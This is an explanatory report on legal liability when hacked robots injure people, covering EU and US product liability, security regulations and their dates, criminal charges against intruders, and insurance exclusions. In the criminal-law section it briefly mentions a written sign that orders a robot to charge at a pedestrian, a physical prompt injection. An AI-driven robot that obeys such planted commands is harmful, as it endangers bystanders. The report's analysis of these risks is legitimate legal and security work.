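To escape liability in Europe on the ground that a flaw was unknown, a maker must prove that nobody could have discovered it, even with the most advanced knowledge available. It isn't enough that the maker's own engineers didn't know. Command injection and shared keys are well-known mistakes, so a maker whose robot has either would probably fail this test even if no one had examined that model. A maker would have a stronger defence if its robot relied on a respected encryption method that mathematicians later broke in a way nobody could have anticipated.

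The maker could lose the defence after the sale. According to the recitals, the relevant knowledge is that available while the robot was within the maker's control, so if a flaw becomes discoverable in the robot's third year, while the maker still controls it, the defence could fail for that flaw from then on. The article itself also mentions the date of sale, so makers could argue that only knowledge available at that date counts. A country that already excludes the defence may keep its exclusion, as Finland is doing. A new exclusion may cover only specific categories of product and must serve the public interest. In the United States, most courts would ask whether the maker could have foreseen the danger and adopted a safer design when it sold the robot.

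**A maker that knew of the flaw but hadn't released a fix** has the weakest case. If the flaw existed at the time of sale, the maker can't argue that it arose later. If it did arise later, through software or a missing security update within the maker's control, the Directive removes that defence. The Directive has no grace period, so a maker that was two weeks from releasing a fix is in much the same position as one that ignored the warning. An American jury might treat the two very differently, because ignoring a known danger can lead to punitive damages.

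Unitree's Go2 EDU is a harder example because its buyers want to run their own code on the robot. The recitals say the Directive doesn't oblige makers to provide updates, but the Directive does make them liable if a missing update leaves the robot unsafe. A court might accept that researchers expect a robot they can program freely, but it is unlikely to accept that they expect strangers to have access to it.

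**The owner ignored the update.** If an owner carelessly refuses an update that would have prevented an attack, and his robot then injures him, a court can reduce his compensation, possibly to nothing. A care-home resident injured by the home's robot has no control over updates. The home's failure to install one is a third party's omission, so if the robot was defective, the maker still owes the resident full compensation. The maker may then seek a contribution from the home under national law.

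The maker can also point to the recitals, which say that it shouldn't be liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. This argument should protect a maker whose robot was safe when sold and became vulnerable only as attacks improved. It is less convincing if the flaw was there from the start, or if the maker could have installed the update automatically.

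### Security duties and their dates

Liability begins after somebody is hurt. Separate European laws require makers to secure their products beforehand.

| Law | Main security duty for robot makers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Protect safety-critical software and data against corruption | 20 January 2027 |
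| Cyber Resilience Act, main rules | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Protect AI systems against manipulation of their data and inputs | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most detailed. From December 2027, makers of connected products will have to ship them with secure default settings, block unauthorised access and fix flaws throughout a support period that must normally last at least five years. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out. The reporting rules already apply, even to robots sold years ago. A maker that learns of an attack on its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The act doesn't cover medical devices or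 products built only for defence, so it wouldn't apply to surgical robots and some military robot dogs.

Since the 2026 amendments, a care-home robot that counts as machinery has fallen outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the Act will regulate robots less than people might expect.

These duties also make compensation claims easier. A maker that sells a robot in 2028 with a flaw it knows attackers could use to move the robot breaks the Cyber Resilience Act, and a court could then presume the robot is defective. For a robot that goes on sale in mid-2027, the family would have to rely on the machinery rules or on what the public is entitled to expect.

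The United States has no general equivalent. Since 2023, makers seeking approval for a connected medical device, such as a surgical robot, have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, treats dangerous security flaws in cars as grounds for a recall. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

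California comes closest to a rule for home robots. Since 2020 it has required connected devices to have reasonable security features, such as a different password for each device, but people can't sue under that law. American courts have also been unsympathetic to owners whose products are merely vulnerable. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a class action by Jeep owners who said they had overpaid for hackable cars, because they hadn't produced evidence of a financial loss. A resident injured by a hijacked robot could show actual harm.

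### Criminal liability of the intruder

An intruder who uses a robot to hurt somebody commits the same crime as if they had used any other weapon, such as assault, manslaughter or murder. Taking over the robot is usually a separate computer crime. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deliberately damaging a computer system can bring up to 20 years in prison if the intruder knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and life if somebody dies. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also allows a life sentence for the most serious attacks that endanger people.

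Hijacking a robot can be harder to prosecute as a computer crime if the robot is unsecured. Germany's basic offence of spying on data requires the intruder to have overcome some protection against access, and a command channel without authentication may not have any. Computer-crime law may also not cover somebody who uses a written sign to order a robot to charge at a pedestrian, because they have arguably not accessed a computer. Prosecutors could still charge them with assault if they meant the robot to hit the pedestrian.

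Security researchers run less legal risk when they test their own robots than when they break into other people's. In the second case, they depend more on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring federal hacking charges over good-faith research.

A victim seldom recovers the cost of their injuries from a convicted intruder. A court can order the intruder to compensate the resident, but few intruders could afford a lifetime of care, and insurance policies generally don't cover harm that the policyholder intended.

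### What insurers exclude

That exclusion doesn't apply to the care home or the maker, because neither intended the harm, but their policies may still leave a gap. According to Mondaq, most cyber policies cover data breaches but expressly exclude bodily injury. A maker's product liability policy may cover injuries, but it was probably not written for a machine that changes its behaviour after the sale. If the liability policy also excludes cyberattacks, as some do, both insurers can refuse to pay when a hijacked robot breaks a resident's hip.

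Homeowners have a similar problem. Their insurance might pay if the robot injures a visitor, but probably not if it records the visitor without permission. Many policies don't mention AI, which leaves homeowners and insurers unsure what is covered.

Insurers are starting to exclude more of these risks from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. It is unclear whether a model that generates a robot's movements would count as generative AI. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks, so a policyholder may need to know who the intruder was to know whether the policy pays.

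Neither the Directive nor the Cyber Resilience Act requires robot makers to carry insurance. The Directive lets countries pay victims from a compensation fund if the maker, importer and representative are all insolvent, but doesn't oblige them to create one. A&O Shearman reports that Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign makers, along with a privately financed fund. Until such rules exist, a care home should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy pays when an unauthorised command injures a resident.
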